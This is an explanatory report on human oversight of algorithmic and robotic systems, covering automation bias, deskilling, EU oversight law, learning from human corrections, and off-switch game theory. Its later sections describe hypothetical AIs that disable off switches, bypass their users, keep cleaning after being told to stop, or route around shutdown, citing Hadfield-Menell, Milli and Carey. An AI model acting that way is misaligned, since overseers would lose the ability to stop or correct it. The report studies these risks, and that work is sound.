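A reviewer who has only the model's information can improve on the model only by weighing that information better, which most bail judges failed to do. The Allegheny workers could notice that the score rested on false zeros only because the county showed them more than the score. But extra information helps only if it is relevant. The weaker bail judges also had information the algorithm lacked, such as whether a defendant had an out-of-state address, and gave it too much weight.

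#### Lost skill

People who use AI may also lose the ability to do the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Sánchez reports that in 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths is unlikely to notice one that it misses.

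This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients or the clinics could explain some of the fall. A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted polyps of at least 5 mm as a convenient substitute for adenomas. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

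The Polish fall equals an odds ratio of about 0.73. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians was 0.76 to 1.12, so a loss of that size seems unlikely for them. But they averaged fewer than 200 colonoscopies each with AI, and several years of daily use could have a different effect. For now, lost skill is a plausible risk, though the evidence conflicts.

#### Responsibility without control

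An organisation can hold a person responsible for a decision without giving her much power over it. A reviewer with hundreds of cases a day may sign each one but have time to examine very few. She also has an incentive to agree with the software, because she can blame it for a mistake if she followed it but not if she overrode it.

Albright found evidence of such incentives among bail judges by comparing cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that the recommendation left judges with less to lose from a mistake. This need not make decisions worse, since fear of blame may have made judges too strict before. But a judge's agreement with an algorithm is weak evidence that the judge has checked the recommendation.

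### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Governments often rely on human review to stop a biased system from treating people unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. Human review therefore did not prevent the discriminatory AI from causing discrimination.

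These reviewers rejected almost half of the advice, but they weren't rejecting the unfair part. Discrimination may be hard to see in a single case, because it is a pattern across many. The fair AI led to less gender bias in the final decisions, though the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The European Commission's summary calls for guidance on when to override. The experiment suggests that an employer would do more good by choosing a fairer system than by adding a reviewer to an unfair one.

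### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still give the person what this report calls a right of appeal, which includes at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

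*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that human involvement has to be meaningful. Having a clerk approve every output should therefore not take a decision outside Article 22, although Wilson and colleagues fear that nominal human involvement sometimes does.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

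These AI Act duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards for complying with the Act. In December 2026, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm can therefore rely on Article 22, but not yet on Article 14.

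### Ben Green's criticism and the replies

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can then adopt a tool it should have rejected, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Before any official relies on an algorithm, Green would make the agency justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

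Much of the evidence since then, including the results on bail judges and the Commission's experiment, supports the first objection. Allegheny is the best counterexample. It suggests that Green's pessimism is too general, because people with good information, experience and real authority can catch some errors.

Replies to Green tend to accept the problem but not the conclusion that oversight rules are a mistake. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that oversight sometimes works but often fails, so the law should require tests of it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief, would use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Green also wants evidence before adoption, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't expressly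 require anyone to measure whether their overrides improve decisions.

An organisation could test official reviewers on cases with known answers, just as it can test whether users rely on a system correctly. It would have to repeat the test after each major update, because the same reviewer can improve decisions made with a 90% accurate model but worsen those made with a 99% accurate one. The test would be harder to run where nobody learns the right answer, as with detained defendants, and it would provide little evidence about errors too rare to include.

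### Reasons for override that don't rest on accuracy

A person may deserve the last word even when she is no more accurate than the system, partly because she, unlike the system, can be held accountable. A court of appeal can demand a judge's reasons, and in some places voters can remove the judge. Accountability doesn't necessarily improve decisions, though. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain, with little change in missed hearings or new arrests.

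Dignity is another reason to involve a person, because someone who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want a person to listen to her, whatever the result. *Better together* points out that legal scholars often connect human oversight with personal autonomy. Under the AI Act, however, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Dignity also requires an actual hearing, so a human judge who decides from a report and announces the result in a five-minute video call offers little of it. A right of appeal may serve dignity better than routine review, with less loss of accuracy, because the reviewer hears from the people who object and leaves the other decisions alone.

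The case for override is strongest when a system might make a rare but disastrous mistake. Counting right and wrong decisions treats all errors as equal, which they often aren't. Suppose that stopping a warehouse robot for no reason costs $50 in lost work, while a collision with a person does $1 million of harm. Pressing the stop button is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above about one in 20,000, so a worker can be right to press it even if almost every stop turns out to be unnecessary. A good safety record gives only limited reassurance, because a new fault can affect many decisions at once, as the false zeros did in Allegheny.

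This argument supports vetoes and shutdowns more than it supports replacing the machine's decision with a human's. Stopping a robot does little harm and is easy to undo. Detaining a defendant whom an algorithm would release may also feel like the cautious choice, but a mistaken detention takes away someone's freedom.

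## What a system can learn from being overruled

A worker who stops a warehouse robot prevents one collision. If the robot's software records the stop and trains on it, she may prevent later collisions too. An override is therefore feedback as well as a decision. A veto marks the system's action as a mistake, much as a thumbs-down does, while a substitution also shows what the person would have done instead.

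Much of the research on learning from overrides is about robots. A person often stands by to take the controls, and her corrections come from situations where the robot fails.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

To teach a robot a task by imitation, a person demonstrates it, and the training algorithm learns to predict her actions from the robot's camera images. But a skilled demonstrator seldom makes mistakes, so her examples contain little about how to recover from them. A car trained only on good driving has no examples of the view from the edge of the road. When it drifts a little, it is in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another mistake.

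Suppose such a car has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and every action after that mistake is also wrong. It will average about 0.5 wrong actions in a 10-step drive and about 37 in a 100-step drive. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner drives, and an expert states the right action for each situation it gets into. The training algorithm then fits a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the rule for who is in control in each round:

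policy in control = β × expert's policy + (1 - β) × learner's policy

If β, the expert's share of control, falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, the learner controls none of the first round, half of the second and three-quarters of the third. More and more of the data then comes from situations its own actions lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger with a human expert on a racing game and with a planning program as the expert on Super Mario Bros. According to *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), feedback of this kind makes errors grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

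DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to give the right action without being fully in control, like a driver turning a steering wheel that may not move the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can be unsafe and probably makes the experts' actions less accurate. In their human-gated version, the expert watches, takes full control when she thinks it necessary, and then hands it back. The system adds her corrections to its training data. In simulated and real driving, this method worked better than either the original DAgger or plain imitation.

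### What robots have learned from corrections

DAgger still imitates the expert, so it can't be expected to do much better than she does. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines corrections with trial and error. An operator watches a robot practise and can take over with a 3D mouse. The robot also learns from its own attempts, using a reward that an image classifier gives only when the task is complete. The operator steps in often at first, then less as the robot improves.

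The software stores all this experience in one collection and copies the corrections into a second, smaller one that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. Training draws equally from both, which gives corrections extra weight. If the small collection holds 4,000 steps and the large one 40,000, a corrected step comes up 11 times as often as a step the robot took alone.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
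|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The imitation learners had the same amount of human data, so the difference comes from how HIL-SERL used it. Corrections explain only part of that difference. In another task, where live corrections would have been impractical, a robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower using only 30 demonstrations and its own practice. It succeeded in 100% of trials, compared with 8% for imitation.

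The company Physical Intelligence used corrections to improve a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a second model estimates the number of steps left until success. The software tags an action "positive" if it leaves the robot sufficiently better off than that estimate and "negative" otherwise, except that human corrections are always tagged "positive". The main model trains on both kinds of action, and in use it is instructed to produce positive ones.

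After this training, the robots succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except folding a wide variety of laundry. On that task and on making espresso, they completed more than twice as many jobs per hour as before and failed about half as often. Each of the two rounds of training for box assembly included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots received no corrections, yet their success rate passed 90% after one round. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot things it wouldn't have tried, but they don't expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed.

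#### Fleets of robots

Robots can also pool their experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in total, with people stepping in when necessary. The robots shared one model, which reached an average score of 0.95. On the four longest tasks, such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, it scored 0.91. The model had scored 0.79 before the practice, and a version of HG-DAgger scored 0.73.

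The score on the long tasks gives credit for each step, so 0.91 doesn't mean that the robots finished 91% of the tasks. A robot that completed seven of eight steps would score 0.88 even if it never served the tea.

Later studies in 2026 reduced the need for people. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), experience from up to 96 robots raised average success on five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3% without new demonstrations or corrections. The robots also beat people doing the same tasks by remote control, with an average lead of 16.7 percentage points. Software can also supply some of the corrections. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots with automatic interventions needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

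In *UniIntervene++* (2026), robots that got mostly automatic help averaged about 90% success on five tasks after 29 to 131 minutes of training. But on some tasks the automatic help alone produced no further successes, and a person had to step in. Human corrections therefore seem most valuable where a robot would otherwise rarely succeed, because it needs successes to learn from.

### What silence tells the learner

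An overseer's inaction is as hard to interpret as Alice's when she leaves a message where it is. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that most methods fail to use the information in this inaction. They model how people decide whether to intervene, so that a robot can also learn when they don't.

How much a robot can learn from an overseer's silence depends on the overseer. Suppose 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and an attentive overseer stops 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Of the actions she lets pass, 4.5% are bad, so her silence is fairly good evidence that an action was good. If she watches only a quarter of the time, 8.7% of the actions she lets pass are bad, which is close to the original 10%, so her silence is almost no evidence. An overseer may also stay silent on purpose. Luo and colleagues found that HIL-SERL's robots improved faster when operators made specific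 corrections and otherwise let the robots explore and make mistakes.

The timing of an override can also mislead a system. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People took over when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps, though its actions at those moments were about as good as at other times. A system that attributes a takeover only to the robot's last action may therefore misidentify the cause.

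*RLIF* (2023) penalises whatever the robot was doing just before a person stepped in. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found that this works well when interventions are very informative and less well when they aren't. The underlying problem is that many different policies can avoid interventions. For example, if an overseer steps in only to prevent collisions, a robot can avoid interventions by standing still.

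### The outcome nobody sees

When an operator stops a robot's hand on its way to a glass, nobody finds out whether the hand would have knocked the glass over. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the data include outcomes only for the decisions that went ahead.

Suppose a bank's model approves 1,000 loans and a loan officer blocks 100 of them. Of the other 900 borrowers, 45 default. The bank can't tell whether five or 50 of the blocked borrowers would have defaulted, because it never lent to them. If it labels all the blocked loans as bad and retrains the model on them, the model will learn to predict the officer's decisions, which may or may not help it predict defaults. The study of 62 bail judges likewise could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

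One solution is to let a small random sample of overruled decisions go ahead. That is reasonable for film recommendations but not for a robot that may be about to hit someone. In a simulation, software can try both actions and compare the results. Alice's email program largely avoids the problem, because she knows where a message belongs without waiting for an outcome.

### Learning the overseer's mistakes

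A system that learns from overrides can also learn the errors in them. The bail algorithm, for example, would probably have become worse if it had trained on the judges' overrides.

Robot operators make mistakes too. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored people's corrections against a model that had already learned the tasks. The corrections were worse than both the model's actions and people's full demonstrations. Some corrections also followed a different plan from the robot's, as when a person grasps an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Copying such a correction could leave the robot switching between two plans.

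Researchers have tried several ways of using imperfect corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses the uncertainty in people's corrections to set how closely the robot must follow them in each situation. *RLIF* learns from a person's decision to step in without assuming that her action was good, because she may correctly see that a robot is failing at a task she can't do herself. Wang and colleagues treat a correction like any other action and judge it by whether the attempt succeeded.

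Judging by success can reward mistakes. If a robot drops a part and the operator finishes the job, the software may credit the robot for the moves that led her to intervene. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because the robot then overestimates how well things are going. Teegavarapu and colleagues address this by keeping two estimates of how good each action is. One adds a bonus to the person's corrections, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions. The software evaluates the earlier steps using the other estimate, which has no bonus, so the bonus doesn't reward the mistake that led to the intervention.

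With this method, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of its 30 test attempts, while it never succeeded with the best rival method. On a pouring task, the success rates were 70% and 30%, but that comparison is weak because there were only ten test attempts.

### Why a learner would accept an override

A HIL-SERL robot can't refuse a correction, because the operator's command replaces its own. A system with more freedom might be able to prevent an override, for example by disabling a stop button or by acting before anyone could object. If its training penalised interventions, it could reduce them by working better or by making it harder for people to intervene.

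*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system that pursues a goal would leave its off switch alone. Almost any goal seems to give the system a reason to disable the switch, since, as co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

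Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

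If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 - 10e

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4, so the robot has no reason to wait for a person who is wrong more than 40% of the time. The robot's own guess that the action is good is also wrong 40% of the time. In this example, then, waiting pays only if the person's judgment is more reliable than the robot's. The more confident the robot is, the better she has to be:

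| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always judges correctly, and that it is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad for her. They also allow for people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

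advantage of waiting = σ² × s - |μ| × c

where s measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what her overrides would cost if they were as random as lightning. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain enough, and her choices informative enough, to outweigh that cost. A car taking a toddler to preschool, in their example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

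A designer can't solve the problem simply by making the robot doubt everything. If it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, it will be less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Others have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) again found that the system will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

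### Uncertainty that runs out

That uncertainty may not last, because a system that learns from people's orders becomes surer of what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a simulated robot that gets an order at every step and infers the person's preferences from those orders. When the person sometimes gives bad orders, this robot can do better than one that always obeys, but only by disobeying some orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

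This is a good result only if the robot's model of the user's preferences includes everything she cares about. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner cannot represent a sleeping baby. Its owner tells it to stop, but everything it can represent favours cleaning, so it treats the order as a mistake and keeps cleaning. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did well in the end.

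Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving a robot too many features instead of too few, and running a trial period in which it obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If the model often can't, the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

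### A person who knows less than the system

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

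| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is bad on average, and to agree on version 2.0. This gives an average value of (-1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user keeps the same rule, and the average rises to (3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she is rational and they want the same thing.

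If the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, it could always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that when the person gets only somewhat more information, or communication is allowed but limited, the assistant's best strategy is sometimes to defer to her less. *Human Control* (2023) similarly requires, among other conditions, that a system of this kind know what the person has observed if it is to respect shutdown.

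### A system with the wrong possibilities in mind

Uncertainty also protects the off switch only if the truth is among the possibilities the system considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which programmers have a 10% chance of making a sign error in the system's goal. A risky action is really worth either 2 or -50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty system calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person tells it can change its choice. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the system can gain in the other cases.

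Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system is free to ignore it, because the faulty system's goal gives it no reason to stop. Carey also considers a system with a built-in rule that it must shut down when told to. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will take that route and cause the large losses again.

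Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown isn't reliable either. A large reward would lead even a system that works well to shut itself down, while a reward that exactly matched what the system expected to lose would fail if avoiding the off switch brought it even a small benefit.

The robot must also lose little or nothing by asking a person. In the worked example, a robot that is 60% confident gains 4 by waiting for a perfect judge, but one that is 99% confident gains only 0.1, so a slight delay could lead it to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

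### What the game doesn't show about existing systems

The off-switch game describes a system designed to serve a person, with realistic uncertainty about what she wants. The robots and chatbots in this report generally don't work this way. A HIL-SERL robot pursues the reward from its image classifier and doesn't account for the possibility that this reward is the wrong goal. The reward model behind a chatbot usually gives each answer a single score, with no measure of uncertainty about what people want.

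The theorems therefore don't predict whether a current chatbot, coding agent or robot would accept an override. Such a system might stop because its training rewarded it for following instructions, or because it has no way to resist, and neither reason depends on the calculation in the game. Developers have to test each system to find out, including in situations where stopping would prevent it from finishing its task.

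An override is safer to rely on when it doesn't depend on what the system has learned, as with the HIL-SERL operator's mouse. Carey's example shows why developers should still check that the system can't bypass it.
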